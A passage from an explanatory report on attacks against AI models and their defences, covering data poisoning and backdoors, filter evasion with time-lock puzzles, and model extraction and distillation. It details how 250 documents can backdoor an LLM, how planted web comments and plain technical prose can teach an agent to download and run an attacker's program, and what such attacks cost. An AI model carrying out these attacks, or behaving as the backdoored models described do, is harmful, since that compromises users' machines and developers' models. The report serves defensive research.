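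Suppose 1,000 models vote on an image, with 620 for "stop sign", 300 for "speed limit" and the rest for other answers. An added example can at worst move one vote from "stop sign" to "speed limit", which narrows the 320-vote lead by two. After 160 additions, the vote is tied at 460 each. The prediction is therefore safe against 160 added examples if "stop sign" wins ties, and 159 if it doesn't. In general, a prediction is safe against a number of added examples equal to about half the lead. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, since it removes one example and adds another, possibly in a different part.

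The guarantee also covers backdoors. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, a 2023 study of such voting schemes, notes that this holds only if the trigger does not fool models trained on unpoisoned data.

The defence reduces accuracy because each model is trained on only a small part of the data. Levine and Feizi measured this tradeoff on 60,000 handwritten digits and 50,000 small colour photographs.

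| Training images | Parts | Accuracy without an attack | Additions or removals that at least half of test images can withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| Colour photographs | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| Colour photographs | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| Colour photographs | 1,000 | 44.5% | No such number |

A model can learn something about handwritten digits from a few dozen examples, so the developer can split the digit data into thousands of parts. The photographs are harder to classify. With 1,000 parts, each model learns from about 50 photographs, and the models' combined vote is wrong more than half the time even without an attack.

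Better engineering may not overcome this limit. If a model needs at least n examples to do a task, a dataset of N examples can be split into at most N/n useful parts, and the guarantee can't exceed half that number. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that no defence of any kind can exceed this bound by more than a constant factor. The conjecture is unproven, but if it's true, the tasks that need the most data are also the hardest to protect.

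That makes the method hard to use for language models. In experiments, 250 planted documents were enough to put a backdoor in a language model. To withstand that many, the winning answer needs a lead of about 500 votes, so the developer would need at least 500 models even if they all agreed. Dividing the training set of 11 trillion tokens that Vassilev and colleagues mention would give each model 22 billion. Training them all needn't cost much more than training one model on everything, but each would be far worse, and the company would have to run all 500 to answer every question. Votes are also harder to count when models write text instead of choosing a label, since two good answers to the same question may have few words in common.

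*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) claims the first guarantees of this type for models that write text. It calculates the minimum number of poisoned examples an attacker would need to make the model produce a chosen output, and covers instruction following, learning from human preferences and agents' use of tools. It concentrates on the later stages of training, and a guarantee about those stages does not rule out a backdoor the model has already learned from web text.

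### Small changes to an image

Certified defences also exist for adversarial examples, where the attacker alters the input instead of the training data. The best known is *randomised smoothing*. Earlier researchers proposed it, and *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the largest guarantee it can give. The defender makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and takes the classifier's most common answer as the prediction. The noise is much larger than the attacker's change and masks it.

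Let σ be the strength of the noise, pA the probability that the classifier gives the most common answer on a noisy copy, and pB the probability that it gives the runner-up. The prediction cannot change as long as the attacker's alteration is smaller than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the two positions are 1.28 and −1.28, and R is about 0.64. In practice the defender has to estimate the probabilities from a sample of noisy copies, so there is a small chance that the guarantee is wrong. The developer chooses how small that chance is, but more certainty requires running the classifier more times.

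R is a distance between two images. It is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each pixel's brightness, where brightness runs from 0 to 1. Within a distance of 0.64, an attacker could change one pixel by 163 of the usual 255 levels of brightness, or 1,000 pixels by about five levels each, which a person would hardly notice. A sticker on a stop sign that changed 1,000 pixels by 100 levels each would be at a distance of about 12, far outside the guarantee.

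More noise allows a larger radius but makes images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues guaranteed a correct answer for 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5, using a classifier that was right 67% of the time without an attack. At a radius of 3, the guaranteed share fell to 12% and accuracy without an attack fell to 44%. They also proved that nobody can guarantee a larger radius from the two probabilities alone, so a better guarantee would need either a classifier that copes better with noise or more knowledge of how the classifier works.

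Smoothing's guarantee requires no assumptions about the classifier, so it holds even for one with a backdoor. But it ensures only that nearby images get the same answer, which may be wrong. Goldwasser and colleagues point out in their 2024 paper that an attacker who builds the classifier can corrupt its answers for a target image and everything near it. The classifier then gives the attacker's answer for the noisy copies too. The earlier paper showed that smoothing can disable a backdoor if the trigger is a small enough change, but that a supplier who knows how much noise to expect can design a trigger that works despite it.

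The guarantee doesn't carry over to the meaning of text. "Pay the invoice" and "Don't pay the invoice" differ by one word, while two requests for the same forbidden instructions may have no words in common. A developer could prove that a model's answer stays the same after, say, three word substitutions, but someone writing a jailbreak can change every word. In prompt injection, the attacker has often written the whole page, so there is no original text to compare it with. Guarantees for agents therefore have to come from other sources, such as designs that restrict what an agent can do regardless of what it reads.

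### Can a filter catch every harmful prompt?

Companies also use filters to screen prompts before they reach the model. A filter runs on every request, so it has to use little computing power and is usually a much smaller program than the model it protects. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves that an attacker can exploit this difference in computing power.

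The proof uses *time-lock puzzles*, which are quick to make but take a set amount of computing time to solve by any method. An attacker hides a harmful request inside a puzzle and disguises the puzzle as an innocent prompt. The disguise is possible because most requests can be worded naturally in many ways, and the choice of wording can encode the puzzle. The model has time to solve the puzzle and follow the request, but a filter that runs significantly faster than the model doesn't, so it can't tell the prompt from an innocent one.

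Two of the theorem's assumptions are realistic. Cryptographers have plausible designs for time-lock puzzles, and companies prefer fast filters. But the theorem proves only that the attack works on some possible model. A model now on sale might fail to decode such a prompt, or might solve the puzzle and still refuse the request. The theorem also wouldn't apply if a host gave the filter as much computing time as the model, which would roughly double the computing needed for each answer. The result therefore rules out a fast filter that is guaranteed to protect every possible model, but it gives no estimate of how many real jailbreaks a company's filter will miss.

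### Why theory says little about copying

Extraction is easy to analyse for very simple models. If a host sells exact answers from a linear formula with 20 variables, a customer can ask 21 well-chosen questions and solve for every number in the formula. Rounding the answers would make the copy less exact. For large models, learning theory gives general limits on how many examples a learner needs, but these grow with the model's complexity. Kaneko, who uses such limits for backdoors, notes that they are loose at the scale of current language models, so a host can't use them to work out how many queries a useful copy would take.

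There is also little theory about how defences affect the risk of extraction, according to *MISLEADER* (2025), which proposes a defence. The paper also criticises a common assumption that copiers send unusual queries that the host can recognise. That assumption is doubtful for deployed models, since a copier's queries can look like anyone else's.

Researchers also don't agree on what a guarantee should cover. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) finds that existing tests assume a copier who sends each prompt once and trains a student model on the unedited answers. A real copier could ask the same question several times, clean up the answers or use other features of the interface, such as the option some hosts give customers to write the beginning of the model's reply. A theorem gives a host little assurance unless it specifies which of these things the copier may do.

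### From theorems to costs

The theorems can settle some questions that testing can't. They show that a buyer can't rule out a backdoor by querying a model, and that a host can't rely on a fast filter to catch everything. They also show that a poisoner who controls only the labelled examples can't make a working trigger rule that is cryptographically impossible to reconstruct.

Costs are harder to derive from a proof. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's measure, the attacker's advantage depends on the smallest budget that succeeds, and among the results here only the certified defences guarantee a minimum for that budget. An attacker facing the vote of 620 to 300 has to plant at least 160 documents, which would cost $1,600 at an invented price of $10 each, or $1.60 if the attacker can publish pages for a cent each. The actual cost could be higher, because the guarantee assumes that every added document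 changes a vote in the worst possible way. Most poisoned documents may not do that, and an attacker might need thousands.

The impossibility theorems show that some attack will succeed, but not that anyone will find it worth the trouble. A criminal who can copy a working jailbreak from a web forum doesn't need time-lock puzzles, and a filter that can't stop attacks using those puzzles may still stop the copied jailbreak. Cryptographic proofs also describe what happens as problems grow, and don't by themselves establish how large a real model's secret must be before a well-funded defender gives up. Someone has to run the attack to find out how many documents it takes to poison a model, or how many queries an attacker must buy to copy one.

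## Experiments on poisoning training data

Researchers used to measure poisoning as a share of the training data. In a 2024 experiment by Yiming Zhang and colleagues, for example, the attacker controlled 0.1% of the text. If an attack needs a fixed share, large models are harder to poison than small ones, because developers train them on more text. In a training set of 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

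Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise a model. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for making the best use of a computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, which gave eight combinations of model and training set, ranging from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each combination and trained it three times with each number.

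Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The attacker wanted the model to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. The team measured this with *perplexity*, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted an increase of 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, models of every size ended up above 200.

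The 250 documents contained 420,000 tokens (250 × 1,680). That is 0.00016% of the largest model's training data and 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training set. The attack worked about equally well on both models, even though the poisoned share was more than 20 times as large for the smallest.

Souly and colleagues suggest that two effects offset each other. A larger model sees more clean text, which might dilute the poison, but it also learns more from each example. The dilution may be weak because the trigger never appears in the clean text, so the model doesn't learn a different response to it there. In these experiments, the attacker didn't need more poisoned documents for a larger training set, contrary to the old assumption. A developer that collects more of the web also gives the attacker more places to plant the same 250 documents.

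### Other behaviours and later training

Gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, so the team also tried a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They inserted it by resuming the training of Pythia, an openly published model with 6.9 billion parameters. Poisoned examples made up between 0.1% and 5% of the data across runs, but the backdoor's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen.

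The same pattern appeared in *fine-tuning*, the later training on a smaller set of chosen examples that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Here the backdoor made Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. In a test of the German backdoor on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 90 poisoned examples produced a success rate above 80% at all three dataset sizes from 1,000 to 100,000. Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to these results, which implies that an attacker facing a hundred times more data needs only about a sixth more poisoned examples to reach 80% success. They warn that other formulas would fit almost as well.

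These backdoors can fade with further training. When the team continued training the German-switching Pythia models on clean text, the success rate fell slowly, and how slowly depended on how they had mixed in the poison. In the Llama tests, training on 100,000 clean examples after all the poisoned ones brought the success rate close to zero. The team also imitated safety training by teaching the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. A hundred such examples cut the GPT-3.5 backdoor's success rate to below 30%, and 2,000 nearly eliminated the one in Pythia. This test favours the defender, who would have to know that the hidden behaviour involved German to choose such examples.

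Souly and colleagues say they did not carry an attack through a developer's whole training process, and their largest model is far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Their finding that an attack needs a roughly constant number of poisoned documents, whatever the model's size, is solid for simple triggers within the sizes tested, but it's a guess for larger models or more complicated attacks.

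### Can an outsider get the documents in?

The researchers put their documents straight into the training set, whereas an outsider has to publish them and hope that a developer collects them. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues argued in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* that an outsider could do this, for example by taking over expired domains on dataset lists or editing Wikipedia. They estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text.

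Wikipedia is closely watched, though, and supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open training collection. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines attacks that plant comments on ordinary websites. It uses 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, to estimate how often a planted comment would reach the final training set.

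| Step | Share that gets through |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives when software converts the page to plain text | 71.9% |
| The page passes simple rules on length, repetition and symbols | 28.8% |
| The page passes a check that it is in English | 40.4% |
| The page passes a quality filter | 47.1% |
| All five steps | 0.13% |

At those odds, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the training set would have to try about 190,000 pages. This would be manageable, because only about 6,500 of them would have a place to comment, and a program could do the posting. Ordinary filters remove most of the poisoned pages, but mainly because they remove most web pages. Pages passed the filters 7.2% of the time with their original comments and 5.5% of the time with planted ones. Graf and colleagues also tested advertisements and found that they wouldn't work,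 because crawlers don't capture the text of the ads.

The attacker's true odds could be worse than Graf and colleagues estimated. They edited stored copies of pages to avoid harming real sites, so their estimate doesn't account for moderators or spam filters deleting comments. Their comments also averaged fewer than 40 words, while the documents in the 2025 experiments averaged 1,680 tokens, and nobody has shown that 250 short comments would have the same effect.

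Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish poison, the kind that had worked reliably with 250 documents. But it preserved about two-thirds of false or slanted claims, because a good rewrite keeps the meaning.

It is also harder to bias a model lastingly with slanted claims. Graf and colleagues trained five models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on small amounts of text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The models then assigned higher probabilities to sentences favouring that company. After clean fine-tuning, about 40% of the effect remained in the smallest model, but less than 15% remained in the one with 709 million parameters. This suggests that lasting bias is harder to create in larger models.

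### Backdoors that survive agent training

The opposite happened in an experiment on agents. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether poisoned web text could make an agent run a hostile command on its user's computer. They trained models of 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then turned each model into an agent that carries out tasks by typing commands, using three further stages of training, all on clean data.

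The hidden behaviour was to run a command that downloads a program from the attacker's server and executes it. The attacker can change that program at any time, so the same command can serve many purposes. The experiment compared two triggers. One was a rare string of symbols that the attacker would have to place where the agent will read it, as in a prompt injection. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which would appear on that company's machines without any action by the attacker.

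Hu and colleagues gave each agent about 1,000 test requests containing the trigger and ran each request 32 times. They counted the attack as successful on a request if the agent produced the hostile command at least once.

| Model size | File path trigger | Rare string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The chance on any single attempt is lower, but an agent that works all day on a company's machines gives the attacker many attempts. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples. Their scores on ordinary benchmarks matched those of unpoisoned models, so a developer that checked only for quality would not notice the poisoning.

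Clean training had little effect on the backdoor in Hu and colleagues' experiment, although it had nearly erased the one in Souly and colleagues' imitation of safety training. The results are compatible because Souly and colleagues trained the model to do the exact opposite of the hidden behaviour, while Hu and colleagues trained it to be a good agent, using examples that didn't include the trigger. A real developer that doesn't suspect a backdoor would be doing the second kind of training.

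The style of the poisoned documents also made a large difference. Some imitated conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the command, while others stated the connection between the two as a fact in ordinary technical prose. With the file path trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model's success rate was 3.2% for the imitated conversations and 92.7% for the plain statements. The plain statements are also harder to filter out of the data because they look much more like normal web text.

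But this attack needed far more poison. 0.1% of the training data is about 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents with the rare string trigger, and the hostile command appeared for only 1.4% of the test requests. That was a single run, and the backdoor worked slightly less often in a run with 20 times as many documents, so the exact figure means little. Even so, 2,500 documents is ten times the number that reliably produced gibberish, and the backdoor rarely fired. Nobody has tested small numbers of documents with the more effective file path trigger.

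It is also unclear how well poisoning works on larger models. Hu and colleagues found that the attack grew stronger with every increase in model size, and they expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable. However, their largest model had 4 billion parameters and was a weak agent, reproducing the reference command exactly in about 12% of ordinary test tasks. In Graf and colleagues' experiment, larger models lost more of the poison's effect. One possible explanation is that clean fine-tuning may shift a model's general preferences without changing a specific rule about an unusual input. If so, large models could be harder to bias and easier to backdoor, but neither team tested this.

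### Poison that a filter can't see

A filter can catch poisoned text only if the text contains some sign of the poisoning. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, built a poisoned dataset with almost no such signs. They told a language model to admire a target, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, and then asked it to answer thousands of ordinary questions as briefly as possible. Next they deleted every answer that mentioned or praised the target. The remaining answers, including one that describes an API as "a software intermediary", look like a dataset for teaching a model to be concise.

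Other models trained on these answers still picked up the preference. Asked to name a favourite in the relevant category, GPT-4.1 named Reagan in 80% of tests, even after the team removed a random tenth of the data. Models trained on answers the same source gave without being told to admire anyone almost never named him. Draganov and colleagues suspect that models learn common associations between a subject and certain habits of wording, and that these pass from one model to the next, but they haven't identified the signal that carries the preference.

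The researchers tested 11 defences applied to the training data. In one, a language model that had not been told about the attack looked for suspicious examples. It flagged between 0.1% and 1.2% of the poisoned examples but 7.8% of a clean dataset, so a flag was no evidence of poisoning. When the researchers told it the exact attack method and target, it flagged between 1.4% and 5.8% of the poisoned examples. The same kinds of filter caught every poisoned example in an older dataset that used an obvious trigger word.

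Removing the flagged examples didn't stop the attack. GPT-4.1 still named Reagan in 64% of tests after the informed filter, and in 60% after another model had paraphrased every answer. The team also trained a classifier on real poisoned examples, which a defender normally wouldn't have. It sorted examples into five categories, the four targets and clean data, and was right only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Filtering with it stopped one of the four attacks.

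This result favors the attacker less than it appears to, because the attack requires much more control over the training data than someone posting on the web has. By default, every example in these datasets was poisoned. When clean examples were mixed in, success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, not the number, so 2,000 among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Souly and colleagues found the reverse for backdoors. A plausible reason is that clean text does little to weaken a backdoor because it doesn't contain the rare trigger, while every clean answer pulls a general preference back towards normal.

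The attack therefore suits a dishonest supplier of training data better than a stranger who publishes text on a website. A developer that buys or downloads a whole dataset of answers can't rely on inspecting it and has to know who made it. Draganov and colleagues tested only short answers, and they didn't check whether a person reading the examples might notice what the filters missed.

### Testing the finished model

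A developer that can't find poison in the data can look for its effects in the trained model. Companies that download other people's models often have to check for tampering this way because they never see the training data.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, created about 800 models with backdoors, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, to find out how well this works. When triggered, some models stopped refusing harmful requests, others labelled dangerous messages as safe, and others turned hostile, either in general or about one named person. The defender had the model's weights and knew which behaviour to worry about, but had no training data and no clean copy for comparison.

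The most successful method, which was also the simplest, added each candidate word to about 150 test prompts and ranked the words by how often they caused the feared behaviour. The true trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. However, Hughes and colleagues had put the trigger in the pool of about 24,000 candidates themselves. A real defender would have to think of it, which is feasible for a single common word but not for a long phrase. Three other, more sophisticated search methods never found the trigger, because they kept finding jailbreaks instead.

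Jailbreaks also cause false alarms in the word search. On one model meant to label messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of random words changed the label, so the trigger's top ranking was not evidence that the search had worked. Hughes and colleagues could remove most of these false hits by calculating from the weights how each word affected the model's safety mechanism. True triggers suppressed it more strongly than the false hits did. They also point out that a model whose labels change this easily is suspicious in itself. A company could refuse to use it without finding the trigger.

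In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) examined poisoning in which a type of task, rather than a trigger word, sets off the behaviour. For instance, a poisoned model might always mention Guatemala when asked for a poem. They poisoned 216 models, training each on 10, 30 or 50 poisoned examples and 1,000 clean ones.

Their method requires querying both the fine-tuned model and the original it came from, but not access to their weights. It first measures how differently the two models predict the next word on each of 141 types of task and selects the three types with the largest differences. It then collects answers to those tasks and looks for words that appear repeatedly in the fine-tuned model's answers but never in the original's.

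The method identified the poisoned task in 117 of the 216 models, or 54%. Many of the attacks it missed had hardly worked. Among the Llama models, it caught 45 of the 53 in which the planted content appeared in at least 60% of answers. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models.

A sample of 30 is small enough to be consistent with a true false-alarm rate anywhere between about 0.1% and 17%. The rate matters because most models are presumably clean. Suppose a company checks 1,000 models, of which ten are poisoned. A test that catches 54% of poisoned models and wrongly flags one clean model in 30 would flag about five poisoned models and 33 clean ones, and the company would have to investigate all 38.

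The results also depend on the auditor's list of tasks. When Sun and colleagues removed the poisoned task from the list, the method classified 100 of 108 poisoned models as clean. It also did worse when the clean training data covered more types of task, as a commercial developer's would. It found eight of 12 poisoned models with 20 types, but at most two with 40 or 100. Checking ten tasks instead of three brought the number back to eight. An attacker who knew the method evaded it by rotating the planted content through five names, so that no single name appeared often enough to be detected.

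Narrower searches can do better. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding models that have learned to write insecure code. The defender chooses a known type of security flaw and supplies prompts where it could occur. The method then checks whether the model keeps producing the same flawed structure, even under different variable names. Yan and colleagues report more than 97% accuracy on 117 models. That is the best figure in this group, but the task is also the easiest, because the defender has to specify the flaw in advance.

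| Method | What the defender needs | What it found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed filter tested by Draganov and colleagues | The training data | 0.1% to 1.2% of poisoned examples | 7.8% of clean examples |
| Word search by Hughes and colleagues | The weights, the feared behaviour and a list containing the trigger | The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases | Up to 97% of random words on one model |
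| Comparison by Sun and colleagues | Queries to the model and its original, and a list of tasks | The poisoned task in 117 of 216 models | 1 of 30 clean models |
| Code scan by Yan and colleagues | Queries, a named type of flaw and suitable prompts | Over 97% accuracy on 117 models | Lower than earlier methods |

Each method works on the kind of poisoning it was built for. Sun and colleagues also ran an earlier scanner that tries to reconstruct trigger words, and it flagged two of four models with such triggers and none of 18 models in which the task was the trigger. A defender who doesn't know what kind of attack to expect would have to run all of these tests and still couldn't conclude that a model was clean. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a supplier can hide a backdoor from any practical test, and these experiments suggest that much simpler backdoors often escape detection too.

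Removing a backdoor without first understanding it is no more reliable. Hughes and colleagues tried *pruning*, which deletes parts of a network in the hope that the backdoor depends on them more than ordinary skills do. In one version, deleting half of a certain type of component cut the success rate of backdoors against refusals from about 21% to 7%, but the models also lost about a quarter of their score on a general knowledge test. Pruning failed on the hostile-tone backdoors, which fired more often than before even after the team had deleted 90% of the network and the models had lost most of their other abilities.

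### What each side has to spend

The attacker's costs vary greatly with the goal. The table below uses Graf and colleagues' odds of about 4% for a comment on a page that accepts comments. It also relies on an invented price of ten cents a comment, to cover accounts and getting past spam filters, and on the assumption that short comments work as well as the documents in the experiments.

| Goal | Poisoned documents | Comments to post | Cost |
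|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | 250 | 6,300 | $630 |
| An agent's hostile command in about 1% of tests | 2,500 | 63,000 | $6,300 |
| The same command in 10% to 93% of tests, depending on the trigger | 500,000 | 12.7 million | $1.3 million |

A hobbyist on RAND's scale of attackers could afford the first, and a lone professional could afford the second. The third slightly exceeds a criminal group's budget. Anyone who posts nearly 13 million comments linking the same trigger to the same command is also likely to attract attention.

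The defender's options are easiest to compare by how much computation they take. By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token, and running one takes two. Developers already run filters that need little computation over everything they collect. Having a 1-billion-parameter model also read all 260 billion training tokens of a 13-billion-parameter model to look for poison would add about 2.6% to the computation for the training run. Testing 24,000 candidate words on 150 prompts each takes 3.6 million answers, which adds about 0.1% at 200 tokens per prompt and answer combined. The comparison by Sun and colleagues takes even less computation. Generating the suspect model's answers on three tasks takes about seven minutes on one high-end chip, and the original model needs a similar run. Training the model again from scratch would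 add another 100% and cause a delay.

Defenders can therefore afford to scan their training data, but it is less clear how much scanning would help. A filter that catches 90% of planted documents forces the attacker to plant ten times as many. In the example, the gibberish attack would still cost only $6,300, but the strong agent backdoor would rise to about $13 million, more than RAND allows for a standard operation by a state. An imperfect filter is worth having against the more dangerous attack, if it can detect the documents at all. Hu and colleagues used plain technical prose to make detection difficult, and nobody has yet measured how many such documents a good filter would catch.

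Filters also discard some clean text by mistake. A filter that rejects 1% of clean documents would throw away about 2.6 billion tokens from the largest training set here to remove at most 420,000 poisoned ones. That may be acceptable for web text, which developers discard in huge quantities anyway. The loss matters more in fine-tuning, where people have often written each example by hand.

Timing helps the defender because, as Souly and colleagues observe, a developer can examine the finished model as well as the data. Most of the defender's difficulty is in discovering that a model has a hidden behaviour. Once someone discovers it in a hosted model, repair may take only a few hundred or a few thousand counterexamples rather than a new training run, if the German test is representative.

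A company can sometimes avoid that problem with agents. The backdoor in Hu and colleagues' experiment works only if the agent can contact the attacker's server and run what it downloads. A company that lets its agent reach only approved addresses would block the command without having to find the trigger or the poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues recommend such controls as more practical than trying to guarantee clean data. These controls don't protect a user who reads and believes a slanted answer caused by the poisoning.

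## Experiments on copying a model through its interface

An attacker can try to copy a model's parameters or only its abilities, which a model with quite different parameters can reproduce. Research on extraction began with simple models. In 2016 Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed that customers of online prediction services could rebuild logistic regressions, decision trees and neural networks from the answers they paid for. A modern language model has billions of parameters, and the best-known attack on a commercial one recovered a single layer. Copying abilities is the greater threat to today's language models because it requires only the ordinary answers that any customer can buy.

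### Recovering a layer from output scores

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues described the single-layer attack in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). A language model picks each word in two steps. It turns the prompt into a list of d numbers, the hidden vector h. It then multiplies h by a matrix W, which has one row for every word in the vocabulary, to get a score for each word:

scores = W × h

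Suppose a toy model has a four-word vocabulary and each of its hidden vectors has two numbers. The rows of W are (1, 0) for "yes", (0, 1) for "no", (1, 1) for "maybe" and (2, −1) for "never". The attacker sees only the scores.

| Prompt | Hidden vector (secret) | yes | no | maybe | never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| B | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| C | (2, −1) | 2 | −1 | 1 | 5 |

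The scores for C equal the scores for A minus those for B. Any further prompt would also give a mixture of the scores for A and B, because all four scores depend on just two hidden numbers. The stacked scores therefore have rank 2 however many prompts the attacker sends, and the attacker can read d from the rank. The attacker also learns W up to a linear transformation, because the scores for A and B are W multiplied by a two-by-two grid of hidden numbers, and the attacker lacks only that grid.

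Rounding errors keep real scores from mixing so exactly. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the attacker instead measures how much each independent direction contributes to the scores and looks for a sudden drop. The number of directions before the drop is d.

Services typically showed scores for only the few most likely words, but some let customers add a bonus to any word they chose. An attacker could use the bonus to move each word into the visible group, read its score and subtract the bonus. Carlini and colleagues recovered all of W for two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20. They estimated that recovering W for GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000.

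Providers then blocked the attack. Boyle and colleagues report that major models no longer accept the queries it used, and according to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, many providers have restricted output scores because of extraction. An attacker may still be able to find a word's score by trial and error, but this takes many queries per word. The restrictions also took away a measure of the model's confidence that honest customers found useful. The defenders won because they could remove the scores and still sell answers.

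An attacker who recovers all of W has only a small part of the model and cannot run it with that alone. If the vocabulary had 100,000 words and each hidden vector had 4,096 numbers, W would hold about 410 million numbers, or 0.4% of a model with 100 billion parameters.

A host can keep offering scores but add random noise to them. If the noise is fresh each time, an attacker can repeat a prompt M times and average the replies, which divides the variance of the noise by M. *Caliber* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that no other way of combining the replies does better in the worst case. In Boyle and colleagues' tests, about 40 repeats were enough to weaken this kind of noise. Both papers propose noise that depends on the input, so that repeating a prompt returns the same noisy scores and averaging does not remove the noise. But the proof covers only the recovery of one input's scores.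 A copier who trains a model on thousands of different inputs can average out some of the noise across them, and Wang and colleagues leave open how many queries that would take.

### Training a student on ordinary answers

Distillation avoids all this because it doesn't need scores. The copier collects prompts, sends them to the teacher and saves the answers. The student is usually a model that someone has already trained and published. The copier trains it further to predict the teacher's answers one token at a time, which means reducing

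loss = −Σ log p(next token of the teacher's answer, given the prompt and the answer so far)

where p is the probability the student assigns. If the teacher wrote "therefore" and the student gave that word a 5% chance, training adjusts the student's weights to make it more likely. Over thousands of answers the student can pick up the teacher's methods as well as its facts, especially when the answers show their working.

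Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, notes that Stanford's Alpaca project copied a model this way in 2023, using 52,000 examples generated by GPT-3.5. Jiang estimates that a few thousand queries cost tens of dollars. No single query reveals that someone is copying the model, since a student doing homework could just as easily send "Solve this equation and show each step."

It is hard to measure how much a student model gains from copying, because it can score well on tests without answering much like its teacher. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods of copying under matched conditions. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters answered 1,000 queries, and a Llama model with 8 billion learned from the answers. One method kept only the answer text from each reply. Its students came within a tenth of a point of the best average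 accuracy on six standard tests, but their replies resembled the teacher's least, with a similarity score of 0.07 against 0.35 for the closest imitator. That difference may not matter to a copier who wants a competing product, but it matters to a host trying to prove copying.

The students may also have learned very little. The simplest method sends questions from a fixed list and trains the student on the replies. With this method, the student's accuracy was 60.7% after 100 queries and 60.5% after 10,000. The student was already a capable model, and most of that score probably came from its earlier training. This weakens many tests of defences, because a defence can seem to fail or work when there was hardly anything to copy.

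### Making the answers less useful

To prevent copying, a host can alter its model's answers so that a student model trained on them learns less. Jiang tested nine such defences. He had a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model answer 10,000 prompts in mathematics, programming and general conversation, then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the altered answers. He also scored the altered answers to find out what honest customers would lose. The table gives four of the nine defences.

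| Defence | Student's maths | Student's code | Student's conversation (out of 10) | Maths accuracy for customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | 78.4% |
| Heavy paraphrasing | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 72% |
| Wrong answers to 30% of prompts | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 60% |
| Answers cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 68% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 12.6% |

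Paraphrasing failed because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning, which is what the student model learns from. Deliberate errors hurt customers more than the copier, who could check the maths and discard the wrong answers. Removing the reasoning was the only measure that had a large effect, and it did so only on mathematics.

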